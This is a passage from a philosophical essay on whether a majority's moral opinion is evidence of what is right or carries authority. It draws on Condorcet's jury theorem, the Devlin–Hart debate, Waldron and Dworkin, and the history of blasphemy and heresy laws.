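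If she bases her forecast on something else, such as a poll in which young people are more critical of prisons than their parents, then her evidence is what young people think today, and she has to ask why they think it. The forecast is also unreliable. Strimling and his colleagues often got the direction of change wrong, even over the few years for which they could check their forecasts.

Critics often object that history has no fixed direction. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) develops a version of the argument that doesn't assume a fixed direction and concludes that this version fails too.

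### Pakistan's stricter laws

Pakistan shows that later laws can be harsher than earlier ones. The religious offences in the British code it inherited carried at most two years in prison. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who seized power in 1977, added heavier penalties. A 1980 law allowed three years in prison for insulting the prophet Muhammad's family or companions, and a 1982 law allowed life imprisonment for defiling the Quran. In 1984 Zia made it a crime for Ahmadis, members of a movement that regards itself as Muslim, to call themselves Muslims. In 1986 a parliament elected under his rule made insulting the prophet punishable by death or life imprisonment, and in 1990 a religious court ruled that death was the only acceptable sentence.

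A general's laws aren't evidence of what most Pakistanis wanted at the time. Judging by Pew's figures, though, probably more than half of adults approved of executing apostates by 2011. Without comparable polls from the 1970s, nobody can tell whether opinion changed before the laws, after them or not at all. Objecting certainly became more dangerous. In 2011 Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, called for changes to the blasphemy law and defended Asia Bibi, and one of his own bodyguards shot him dead. Some lawyers threw rose petals over the killer when he came to court.

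A supporter of the laws could call these changes progress, and it may look arrogant for people in other countries to call them regress. Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* discusses the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's attempt to avoid this arrogance. Jaeggi defines progress as change through learning and problem-solving, which lets different societies progress in different ways.

By that standard, and by Anderson's, Pakistan's changes look bad whether or not blasphemy deserves punishment. A military ruler began them, the Ahmadis had no real say in the law that targeted them, and a politician was killed for criticising the blasphemy law. If Pakistanis had adopted the same laws after an open debate that included Ahmadis and Christians, the process would be much harder to fault.

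The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers increasingly see progress as possible but local and non-linear, so gains in one place or on one question may not spread or last. A majority therefore can't assume it is right just because it came later.

### Religious freedom and farm animals

Most people in Western countries today think that the state should not punish heretics and that it is acceptable to raise animals for food as farms now do. We can apply these ideas to each opinion by asking who was heard, who gains from it, and whether it is safe to disagree.

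Nearly everyone concerned has had a say on religious freedom. Atheists, converts, bishops and believers who want protection from insult all argue about it in public. Most people benefit from the freedom, including the minorities who disagree with them, because almost every creed is heresy to somebody. The main burden falls on devout people who have to hear what they love insulted, and they are free to object. A Dubliner who wants Ireland to bring back its blasphemy law can campaign for it without fear of prison. Pakistani opinion in favour of blasphemy laws has not been exposed to anything like this open disagreement.

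The opinion about farm animals does much worse on the first two questions. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. An animal can struggle or try to escape, but it can't testify, organise a boycott or explain what it would accept. It depends on human advocates, as slaves in the colonies largely did in the British campaign that Tam describes. Almost everyone who judges the question benefits from one answer, since roughly 95% of Americans eat meat.

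There is some evidence that this benefit affects people's judgment. In 2010 the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave some volunteers dried beef to eat and others nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef expressed less moral concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Smyth's distinction would lead us to look for this kind of effect. If people think less of cows because they eat them, their low opinion of cows rationalizes the eating rather than explaining it.

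Dissent about farming is mostly safe. Anyone can publish an attack on it, although several American states have passed laws against secret filming on farms, some of which judges have struck down. Advocates have also won at the ballot box. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters supported a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Animals can therefore gain some protection without a mass movement of their own, which counts against the view that only the oppressed can correct the bias of the powerful. The vote also shows that people who approve of eating meat can still object to how farms produce it.

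A defender of farming could rightly object that carrots can't protest either, and that everyone who eats them benefits, yet this is no reason to doubt that eating them is acceptable. So the first two questions matter only where there is some reason to think that the silent party has interests. There is such a reason for pigs and chickens, because they have nervous systems much like ours and react to injury in similar ways. The comparison doesn't prove that the majority is wrong about them, but it does make the majority's approval of farming weaker evidence than its approval of religious freedom, even though the same people hold both opinions.

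## How much a majority's moral view counts as evidence

A majority that has made terrible mistakes can still be worth consulting, just as a doctor who once missed a tumour may be the best doctor in town. The weak form of the evidential claim is only that most people's approval is usually the best available guide to what is right. Its reliability depends on how often individuals are right and how they formed their opinions. Mathematicians have studied both factors since the eighteenth century.

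### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of picking the correct answer, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

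For an odd number of voters *n*, each with competence *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The sum covers every way the correct side can win. With three voters of competence 0.6, the probability that exactly two are right is 0.432 and the probability that all three are right is 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

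To see why extra voters help, suppose two more people join the group and every voter has a 0.6 chance of being right. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing voters were split by a single vote. Pairing off the opposing votes then leaves one deciding voter. The newcomers correct a mistake if that voter is wrong and both of them are right, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.144. They spoil a correct decision if that voter is right and both of them are wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. The first probability is larger whenever each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

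In large groups, small differences in competence greatly change how likely the majority is to be right. If competence is 0.51, the majority in a group of 1,001 voters is right with a probability of about 0.74, and in a group of 10,001 with a probability of about 0.98. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) gives a figure of about 0.99999999987 for 100,000 voters. But if competence is 0.49, the probability falls to about 0.26 for 1,001 voters and about 0.02 for 10,001. If we knew that the members of a large group were each slightly worse than chance, the majority's view would be strong evidence for the opposite view.

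Equal competence matters too. If a judge who is right 80% of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 74% of the time.

The strength of the evidence from a particular vote also depends on the theorem's assumptions. In the imaginary town, nine hundred adults approve of flogging the man who cursed God and a hundred don't, a margin of 800. If each had a competence of 0.51 and judged independently, the vote would favour the flogging by odds of (0.51/0.49)^800, or about 80 trillion to one. These odds aren't credible, because a thousand independent people with a competence of 0.51 would split roughly 510 to 490 and practically never 900 to 100. A vote that lopsided suggests that the question was easy or that something led people to the same answer.

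### When people repeat their preachers

Suppose that 1,001 people split almost evenly into five groups, and that everyone in a group repeats the opinion of its preacher. Each preacher judges independently and has a 60% chance of being right. The followers add no judgments of their own, so the majority is right whenever at least three preachers are, which happens about 68% of the time. If all 1,001 people had judged independently with the same chance of being right, the chance of a wrong majority would have been less than one in a billion.

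If four of the five preachers approve of the flogging, about eight hundred people will approve and two hundred will not. This evidence favours the view that the flogging is right by odds of only about 3.4 to one, even though the support looks overwhelming. A visitor who started out 50% confident that the flogging was right should become about 77% confident.

Pierre Bayle saw the problem a century before Condorcet. After Louis XIV closed the Protestant academy where he taught, Bayle moved to Rotterdam in 1681 with the manuscript of a book about comets, according to Liberty Fund's *Bayle & Religious Conflict*. Most people thought comets were warnings of disaster, and even the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler saw them as signs. Bayle suspected that if we could watch people adopt such an opinion, we would find a vast number relying on the authority of two or three, who they assumed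 had looked into it.

Even occasional copying can do this kind of damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise judges alone. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, has a 0.6 probability of being right when judging alone, and that the others copy the leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. This is below one half, so the majority of a large crowd will usually be wrong too. With the same 0.6 probability, a very large crowd is no more reliable than its leader if people copy more than one time in six.

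| How 1,001 people with a competence of 0.6 form their opinions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges alone | Almost 100% |
| Each copies a leader one time in ten | 99.8% |
| Each copies a leader one time in five | 64% |
| Five groups repeat five preachers | 68% |
| Everyone repeats one preacher | 60% |

A medieval peasant who had heard five preachers might have heard only one opinion, because all five had probably learned it from the same Church. If a million such people agreed that heretics should die, their agreement would add little evidence to the opinion of the few who had worked out the case for it. Some of those few, like Aquinas, were careful thinkers, but anyone can assess Aquinas's argument by reading it, and having more people repeat it doesn't make it stronger.

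Fear weakens the evidence further. If everyone in the town would claim to approve of the flogging whatever they privately thought, their agreement would be no evidence that it was right. So even if support for burning heretics was as widespread as it seems, it is very weak evidence that the burnings were right.

People in modern democracies can hear more opinions and contradict them more safely, so their agreement is usually stronger evidence. But their opinions still come from far fewer sources than there are voters. If most members of two political parties take their view of a moral question from their leaders, a national poll may be measuring only a handful of independent opinions.

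### Evidence that misleads everyone

A secret ballot or a ban on discussion wouldn't make voters independent, because they can still be misled by the same things. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It stops them from talking to one another and adopts the majority view. The advisers have all read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they interpret the reports with the same mistaken theory. Even bad weather that gave all of them headaches could lead them to make the same mistake.

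In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List raise the same problem about courts. Condorcet's independence assumption requires that nothing affects all the jurors' votes except whether the defendant is guilty. But the jurors all hear the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, a thousand jurors are not much more likely to find out than twelve.

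Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to treat votes as independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters. A voter's chance of being right then varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on easy problems, but on difficult ones, where the shared evidence is misleading, it is below one half, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

They assume that people face easy problems more often than difficult ones. More precisely, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on. They prove that larger groups are then more reliable, as Condorcet thought, but that their reliability approaches a ceiling. This ceiling is the proportion of problems that are easy, plus half the proportion on which competence is exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, even a very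 large group will be right only about 80% of the time.

The limit on a majority's accuracy can be low. In one of their illustrations, a voter's probability of being right is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. Such a voter is right 57% of the time on average. Millions of these voters deciding by majority would be right 65% of the time, only eight points more.

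A crowd can even do worse than one of its members. Suppose each person has a competence of 0.99 on half of all problems, which are easy, and 0.49 on the other half, which are slightly misleading. One person is right 74% of the time. A very large crowd gets all the easy problems right and all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time. This example violates the assumption about competence, because 0.49 is common and 0.51 never occurs.

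This revised theorem fits the history of heresy much better than Condorcet's does. Whether it is wrong to poison a well was presumably an easy question in sixteenth-century Geneva. Whether to burn Servetus was a difficult one, because sermons, rumours and fear of God's anger all pushed people towards burning him. The same people could be right about the well and wrong about Servetus, with large majorities both times, so they could not have used the size of the majority to tell an easy question from a difficult one.

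Better evidence raises the ceiling on how reliable a majority can be, but adding voters doesn't. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore think discussion and education matter a great deal, whereas in Condorcet's model a large enough crowd hardly needs them. Discussion exposes people to more of the same influences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it usually makes up for this by improving their judgment, although it can also spread misleading evidence.

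New participants also add more evidence when they bring new information than when they only reinterpret what is already known. Asking another hundred townspeople who have never been flogged would add little to what the first nine hundred knew, but the man they flogged could tell them what it was like.

### Whether a vote can find moral answers

Jury theorems apply only to questions whose correct answers don't depend on the vote, so the theorems are no use to anyone who accepts the constitutive claim. But someone can use them without being a moral realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a moral standard people have constructed together could also supply the correct answers, provided it existed before the vote. A relativist who appeals to a town's deeper standards could therefore ask how reliably the townspeople apply them.

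People must also be answering the same question. In an election, some voters may choose the candidate who would do most for the public good, while others choose the one who would best satisfy people's wishes. Similarly, some of the nine hundred may be judging what justice requires, and others may only want a quieter marketplace. If everyone voted for what suited them, the result could show only what suits most people.

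Another difficulty is that the right answer may be very specific. Suppose the just sentence for a certain robbery is exactly seven years. Even thoughtful people may usually say no when asked whether seven years is the just sentence, so they would be right less than half the time. A jury theorem for several options helps a little. If people choose between flogging, banishing and releasing the robber, each person needs only to be more likely to pick the right option than either of the others. Suppose each picks the right option with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.3. In a large enough town, the right option will almost certainly get the most votes, although most people will have picked a wrong one. But this too depends on people judging independently.

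The hardest assumption to defend is that people are more likely to be right than wrong about moral questions. Nobody can measure how often they are right, because that would require a list of correct moral answers. Nearly everyone knows that murder and theft are wrong, so people plausibly do better than chance on average across all moral questions. But people appeal to majority opinion about disputed questions, and these may be the ones on which shared evidence is most likely to mislead.

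### Taking someone else's word about morality

Even if a majority is more likely to be right than a particular citizen, it may still seem wrong for her simply to adopt its view. Hardly anyone minds taking a plumber's word about a boiler, but it would be strange if a townswoman's only reason for thinking it wrong to flog a blasphemer were that her sister-in-law, who is usually right about such things, had told her so. She may be right, but she couldn't explain to the man doing the flogging why he should stop.

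The philosopher Alison Hills thinks normal adults have strong reasons not to rely on other people's word about morality, though she allows for exceptions. She thinks people should understand *why* an act is right or wrong, and that being told the answer doesn't give them this understanding.

Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, sees the oddness of moral deference as a clue to what morality is. According to *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden, 2015), she argues that this oddness is much easier to explain if there are strictly no moral truths, because there would then be nothing to be an expert about. If there are no moral truths, the evidential claim is also undermined, since the approval of the nine hundred can't be evidence of a truth that doesn't exist.

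Reisner and Van Weelden defend deference with a story about Gillian, a sailor who runs aground on an island whose inhabitants are at war. She meets a man who may mean her harm, and she can be sure of escaping only if she shoots him with a harpoon gun. She expects to face many more such choices with no time to think. Before going ashore, she could have picked up a device that shows her the moral beliefs of an expert, someone whose moral beliefs are much more likely to be true than other people's. Or she could have taken a pill that speeds up her own reasoning, so that she immediately reaches conclusions she would otherwise have reached slowly.

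Opponents of deference should presumably recommend the pill. But Gillian knows she is more likely to make mistakes with the pill than with the device, and one of those mistakes could kill an innocent man. It is hard to see why he should bear that risk so that she can think for herself.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, generalises the same concern about risk. He agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. But he argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert.

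A calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a magistrate is right about 70% of moral questions and her colleague about 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the colleague will be right on about 27 of those, or four in five. If the magistrate always follows her own judgment, the people she sentences will suffer for her additional mistakes.

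Enoch has the better argument when someone must act and other people would suffer from a mistake. Hills gives a good reason to keep thinking about the question afterwards. But the magistrate would already have to know the answers to find out that her colleague is right 90% of the time. Michael Cholbi, whom Reisner and Van Weelden mention, has argued that nobody can identify moral experts. If he is right, Enoch's duty would seldom apply in practice.

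A thousand independent people who were each right 60% of the time would, as a group, easily meet Reisner and Van Weelden's definition of an expert, but a thousand people repeating one preacher would not. A citizen can't tell from the count alone which kind of majority she faces. She can take a majority seriously without deferring to it, by becoming somewhat less confident in her own view or by reconsidering the question.

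### Whether dissenters do better

The dissenters people remember, such as Castellio, are a misleading sample, so their example is not a good reason to trust people who oppose majorities.

Suppose that in one century dissenters put forward 200 unpopular moral views, of which ten are right and later win general acceptance. Historians write about all ten, plus five wrong views that became notorious. A reader who knew only these fifteen would think dissenters were right two-thirds of the time, when they were right one time in twenty.

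Some of the forgotten views were terrible. In the 1850s, most white Americans who defended slavery thought it suitable only for Black people, but the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that white labourers would be better off as slaves too. Few people agreed with him, and he was further from the truth than the majority he opposed.

Dissenters have also persecuted people when they had the power to. Anabaptists rejected infant baptism, and Catholics and Protestants executed them for it. In 1534 Anabaptists took control of the German city of Münster and drove out residents who refused to be baptised again. Their leader, Jan van Leiden, had opponents put to death. The Puritans of Massachusetts, many of whom had left England to escape its bishops, hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661.

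Bayle and his friend and patron Pierre Jurieu had taught together at the Protestant academy and moved to Rotterdam at the same time. Although Jurieu was a refugee from persecution, he defended the right of Protestant rulers to suppress false religion. He later accused Bayle of atheism, and Bayle complained that Jurieu wanted church courts to condemn him without a hearing. In 1693 the city took away Bayle's teaching post.

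Some persecuted dissenters had learned that it was wrong to persecute *them*, which is much easier to learn than that it is wrong to persecute anyone. Dissenters' judgments are also no more independent than anyone else's if they all follow one prophet. The agreement of several thousand people in Münster may have been worth no more as evidence than the opinion of their prophet, Jan van Leiden.

One good reason to pay special attention to dissenters where dissent is dangerous is that an objection can be much stronger evidence than an approval. Suppose a townsman has a 3% chance of speaking out against the flogging if it is wrong, but only a 1% chance if it is right. An objection then favours the view that the flogging is wrong by three to one. An approval favours the view that it is right by only 99 to 97, because almost everyone approves in either case. If people decided independently whether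 to speak, it would take about 54 approvals to outweigh one objection.

The calculation holds only if people are more likely to object when the flogging really is wrong. If the objectors just enjoy quarrelling with their neighbours, their objections are no evidence that it is wrong. A dissenter's courage shows that he is sincere, but sincere people can be badly wrong, as Jan van Leiden's followers were when they risked their lives for him.

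### When numbers should change someone's mind

Other people's disagreement is evidence against a moral belief only to the extent that they would have been less likely to disagree if the belief were true. Suppose a woman thinks about the flogging by herself and is 70% confident that it is wrong. She then learns that 800 of the town's 1,000 adults approve of it.

If the eight hundred follow four of five independent preachers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the other two hundred follow the fifth, her confidence should fall to about 41%. If all eight hundred follow one such preacher and the other two hundred have no opinion, it should fall only to about 61%. And if the eight hundred would have said they approved whatever they thought, it should stay at 70%, even though the number who say they approve is the same in all three cases.

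She should therefore give a majority's view the most weight when its members reached it by different routes and could safely have said something else. If Catholics, Muslims and atheists who disagree about nearly everything else all think that her country's prisons are cruel, they are unlikely to have copied the view from one another. Their agreement is even better evidence if it goes against their own interests, as when people support better prisons that they would have to pay for. She should also give extra weight to the views of people who have been in prison, because they know things about it that she doesn't.

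In *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a way to find out how far a belief depends on other people sharing it. The title refers to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in the 1950s that many people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Alexander imagines waking up to learn that his life has been a simulation and that nobody in the real world shares one of his moral beliefs. He thinks he would tell everyone else they were wrong if the belief was that abortion is acceptable, but he doesn't think he could say much in his defence if it was that eating meat is acceptable.

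This is a good test of whether someone has reasons for a belief, but a poor test of whether the belief is true. One reader who tried a similar experiment on abortion came to the opposite conclusion and stopped being pro-choice. Alexander also describes a dream in which God told him that Christianity had been right all along. This felt obvious in the dream, but when he woke up, it felt just as obvious that it had only been a dream. He values such feelings because they help him take unfamiliar views seriously. But the feeling that a view is obvious is weak evidence for it if the same view can feel absurd in another setting.

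If someone has no reasons of her own for a moral view, she has been relying on other people's judgment, and she should be no more confident than that judgment deserves. If she does have reasons, she can compare them with the majority's. Learning that thousands of people reject her argument should make her check it again, particularly if they have understood it. If she still finds no mistake, she should become less confident unless she can explain why they went wrong in a way that doesn't apply equally to her.

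## What a majority may decide even if it can be wrong

Majorities have been wrong about serious moral questions, but so have kings, bishops and judges. If being fallible disqualified people from making decisions, nobody could make any. The history of heresy laws therefore doesn't refute the authority claim, the claim that the majority is entitled to decide what will be done even if it decides wrongly. Anyone who accepts that claim still has to say how far it extends. A town may be entitled to vote on where to dig a well but not on what people may say about God.

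### Devlin on protecting a shared morality

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. Its members argued that some matters of private morality are "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this principle in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), a lecture to the British Academy.

Devlin began with English law, which did not let a murderer defend himself by proving that his victim had agreed to die. He inferred that murder is an offence against society and its moral principles as well as against the victim. He then argued that every society depends on shared ideas about how to live, which he called "the invisible bonds of common thought", and that it falls apart if those bonds loosen too far. He reasoned that since a state may punish treason to protect its government, it may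 also punish immorality to protect its morals, and he saw no theoretical limit to either power. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if half the population did the same.

Heresy was one of Devlin's examples. The English had once denied people the right to practise it because they thought it destroyed society, but by 1959 they regarded a man's religion as his own affair. Devlin quoted a judge who said in 1797 that blasphemy tended "to dissolve all the bonds and obligations of civil society". By 1908 another judge could say that a man was free to teach what he pleased about religion, though not about morals. Devlin used these quotations to show that judges had always thought a common morality necessary. But the first judge's prediction failed, since the English became much freer to attack religion and their society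 did not dissolve.

Devlin did not think a majority's disapproval was enough. He pointed out that nine men in ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still think it is none of their business. His test was whether any 12 people drawn at random for a jury could be expected to agree, after discussing it, that the practice was immoral. This is much more demanding than a majority vote. If 90% of a town condemns something, the chance that 12 random people all condemn it before they start talking is only about 28%. For that chance to reach 50%, more than 94% of the town would have to condemn it.

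He also wanted the law to respect privacy where it could, and to act slowly, because public indignation might fade within a generation. But he took deep and genuine disgust in the ordinary person as a good sign that a practice had reached the limits of tolerance. He thought no society could do without disgust, and mentioned cruelty to animals, which revolted people in 1959 although earlier generations had hardly minded it.

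### Hart on accepted and critical morality

In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished positive morality, the morality a society actually accepts, from critical morality, the general principles people use to judge that society's rules and institutions. Whether the law should enforce positive morality is a question for critical morality, so showing that most people want it enforced doesn't settle the question, just as the popularity of laws against relationships between Black and white people didn't show that those laws were justified.

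Devlin had used critical morality himself. He defended a society's right to preserve itself as a principle that any rational person could accept, not as something the English happened to believe. Hart doubted that it was such a principle. Whether a society may take steps to survive depends on what the steps are and what the society is like. If it is mainly devoted to persecuting a minority, it might be better for it to disintegrate.

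Hart also thought Devlin had confused two claims. A society probably can't survive without some shared rules, such as those against killing and theft, but it doesn't follow that it needs every moral belief it holds. If "society" means people who share all their present moral beliefs, then any change in those beliefs destroys it, but that could be harmless. If Devlin meant that people would stop cooperating, he needed evidence, and Hart thought he had no more than the emperor Justinian had for claiming that homosexuality caused earthquakes.

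Devlin answered in a 1965 book that he had never claimed that every departure from shared morality threatens society, only that immorality, like subversion, can. That is reasonable up to a point, because the police don't wait for proof that a plot would succeed. But they do look for weapons and plans, and it is hard to say what the equivalent evidence would be against a man who curses God in a marketplace.

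Hart used the term "moral populism" for the view that the majority has a moral right to dictate how everyone lives. He thought people came to hold it by confusing two claims: that political power is safest with the majority, and that nobody may criticise or resist what the majority does with that power. A democrat can accept the first and reject the second. The label doesn't quite fit Devlin, who refused to rely on counting heads, but it is partly fair, because he thought a strong and widespread enough feeling could justify a punishment even if the people who had it couldn't give a reason for it.

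### Dworkin's test for a moral conviction

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin agreed with Devlin that a community's morality counts, but he thought Devlin had mistaken public feeling for morality. Guest (2014), in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*, describes the test Dworkin used to tell them apart. A person with a moral conviction must be able to give some reason for it, though not necessarily a sophisticated one. Prejudice, factual claims without evidence, bare emotional reactions, and the fact that somebody else said so don't count as reasons.

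In the imaginary town, 900 of the 1,000 adults want to flog the man who cursed God. Suppose 400 of them are repeating their preacher, 200 feel sick when they think of the curse but can give no other reason, 100 have always despised the man's family, and 50 say he will bring an earthquake. The remaining 150 say that people owe reverence to the God who made them, and that the man publicly showed contempt for what his neighbours love most. Only these 150 have expressed a moral conviction, so the town has far less of a shared morality about blasphemy than the total of 900 suggested.

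Who passes Dworkin's test depends on details it leaves open. Guest allows that religious authority may be a special kind of reason, and if so, some of the four hundred could pass by saying that they trust their preacher to explain God's commands. A belief about earthquakes that looks like a rationalization today may have met the ordinary standards of evidence in Justinian's time.

The hundred who oppose the flogging have to take the test too, and so do people today. Most people in Western countries reject punishment for blasphemy, but many might struggle to give a better reason than "It's a free country."

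A defender of Devlin could object that Dworkin's test favours articulate people, since someone who can't explain why it is wrong to torture a cat isn't merely prejudiced. But Dworkin would accept "it hurts the cat" as a reason. The more serious limitation is that the test identifies moral convictions without showing which are true. Thomas Aquinas, who compared heretics to forgers, would pass it more easily than most of his modern critics.

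### Waldron on equal respect

Even if everyone in the town had passed Dworkin's test, they might still disagree about the flogging and need a decision. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks what anyone could say to a citizen who lost such a vote and wants to know why these people were entitled to decide, and why they didn't give more weight to those who agreed with her. In a fair assembly, the answers are that she had a vote like everybody else, and that giving her side more weight would have meant giving her neighbours less. Majority decision gives each person's opinion the greatest weight it can have if all opinions count equally. This is a reason to respect the result even if the voters were no more likely to be right than wrong, so it doesn't depend on the jury theorem.

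In a related result from 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give an answer, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond to changes of mind, so that one voter who switches sides can break a tie. Requiring two thirds of the town to abolish flogging would not treat both options alike, because 600 votes to abolish it would lose to 400 votes to keep it. A coin toss would treat all voters alike but would not respond to their votes.

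The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that this view of respect is too narrow. A man tied to a whipping post may not feel that having one vote in a thousand meant his neighbours respected him equally. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Beitz's objection and also rejects Waldron's argument that disagreement by itself obliges a democratic government to be neutral. Waldron can answer that people also disagree about which outcomes are respectful. If the town overrules a vote because the result was disrespectful, somebody's opinion about respect has counted for more than everybody else's.

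That answer is good, but it applies to procedures as well. People also disagree about who should have a vote and whether majorities should decide at all, and they can't settle those questions by majority vote without assuming the answer. Anyone who defends majority decision has to treat some claims about equality as correct whether or not the majority accepts them. Waldron does this for the right to vote, so Beitz can ask why he shouldn't also do it for the right not to be flogged for one's beliefs.

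Waldron accepts some restrictions on what a majority may decide. Dworkin persuaded him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on which of them to throw overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave, though everybody can see who the oldest person is. A law against cursing God is also general in form, but the devout majority who vote for it know they will never break it.

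### Tocqueville on the tyranny of the majority

Alexis de Tocqueville compared a majority to a single person whose opinions and interests conflict with those of another person, the minority. Everyone admits that a man with absolute power may abuse it against his opponents, so Tocqueville saw no reason to trust a majority with the same power. He worried that a wronged person in America had no one to appeal to, because public opinion was the majority's opinion, the majority chose the legislature and the executive, and a jury was the majority sitting in court.

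He gave an example from Baltimore in 1812, where a newspaper opposed the popular war against Britain. A mob wrecked its presses and attacked its editors' house. The militia ignored the call for help, so the magistrates put the journalists in prison to protect them. The mob broke into the prison, killed one journalist and left others for dead. A jury acquitted the accused.

A majority of Baltimore's voters had not chosen any of this. Waldron would add that losing a vote is different from suffering tyranny. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. Women are on both sides of the abortion debate, for example. Tyranny is a much greater danger when the same small group loses the vote and has its rights at stake, which is roughly the blasphemer's position.

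Rules that protect minorities can also be used against other minorities. The US House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and Southern senators blocked each one by filibustering or threatening to. They were a minority defending themselves against a national majority, and they left Black Southerners without the protection the House had voted to give them. Tocqueville accepted that some power in every society must be supreme, but he wanted obstacles that would slow it down and give it time to moderate itself.

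### Barnette and the errors of courts

A constitution enforced by judges is the best-known obstacle of this kind. In 1942 West Virginia's Board of Education ordered schoolchildren to salute the American flag. Jehovah's Witnesses refused, believing that the Bible forbade it. Schools could expel the children, and the state could then prosecute their parents for the absence. Two years earlier, in a case involving the Gobitis family, the Supreme Court had allowed a similar rule by eight votes to one. The Court overturned that decision in 1943, in *Board of Education v. Barnette*, and struck down the compulsory salute.

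Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the majority that freedoms such as speech and worship "depend on the outcome of no elections". He listed the Inquisition among past attempts to force people to agree, and argued that those who begin by suppressing dissent soon find themselves killing dissenters.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who was Jewish, dissented. He said that he belonged to the most persecuted minority in history and that he personally shared the majority's views about liberty. But he thought a judge should ask only whether reasonable legislators could have passed the law. Legislators answer to the public and can write exemptions for people with religious scruples, while a court can only strike a law down.

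Frankfurter's argument is stronger than it seems next to Jackson's prose, because courts make terrible mistakes too. In *Dred Scott* (1857) the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. In *Korematsu* (1944), a year after the flag case, it upheld the conviction of a Japanese American for staying in his home in defiance of a military order. Hugo Black, who had voted to protect the Witnesses, wrote the opinion. Elected politicians had also shown tolerance on the flag before the Court did. Jackson himself noted that Congress's 1942 law on the pledge set no penalty for refusing to join in.

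Judges also settle their disagreements by voting. In *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, Waldron (2014) asks why they use majority voting as everyone else does. The Supreme Court upheld the West Virginia children's rights by six votes to three, so those rights did depend on a vote, though only among nine people.

A defender of constitutional courts can accept all this and argue that two chances to stop a bad law are better than one. Suppose the legislature approves 20% of the unjust laws that come before it and rejects 20% of the just ones, and the court makes mistakes at the same rates. If their errors are independent and a law needs the approval of both, only 4% of unjust laws will take effect, but 36% of just laws will fail. This is a good trade if wrongly punishing people for their beliefs is much worse than wrongly leaving them alone, but a bad one for laws such as a ban on child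 labour, where blocking a just law leaves people without protection. The benefit also shrinks if judges share the public's fears, as they seem to have done in *Korematsu*.

### The end of blasphemy law in England

English judges created the offence of blasphemy. In 1675 Chief Justice Matthew Hale, whom Devlin quotes, ruled that calling religion a cheat dissolved the obligations that preserve civil society. Three centuries later many lawyers thought the offence was obsolete, because nobody had been convicted of it since 1921.

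In 1976 the newspaper *Gay News* published a poem by James Kirkup in which a Roman centurion describes having sex with the body of the crucified Christ. Mary Whitehouse, who campaigned against indecency in broadcasting, brought a private prosecution against the paper and its editor, Denis Lemon. The jury convicted them in 1977 by ten votes to two. The judge fined both and gave Lemon a suspended prison sentence, which the Court of Appeal later removed.

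In *Whitehouse v Lemon* (1979) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the convictions by three votes to two. The prosecution had to prove only that Lemon meant to publish a poem that was in fact blasphemous, not that he meant to shock Christians. Lord Scarman, one of the three judges in the majority, wanted the offence to protect other religions too, but it never did. In 1990 the High Court refused to let a Muslim prosecute Salman Rushdie over *The Satanic Verses*.

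Christian campaigners tried to use the law again over the BBC's broadcast of the musical *Jerry Springer: The Opera*, but judges blocked the prosecution in 2007. Parliament abolished the offence in England and Wales the following year.

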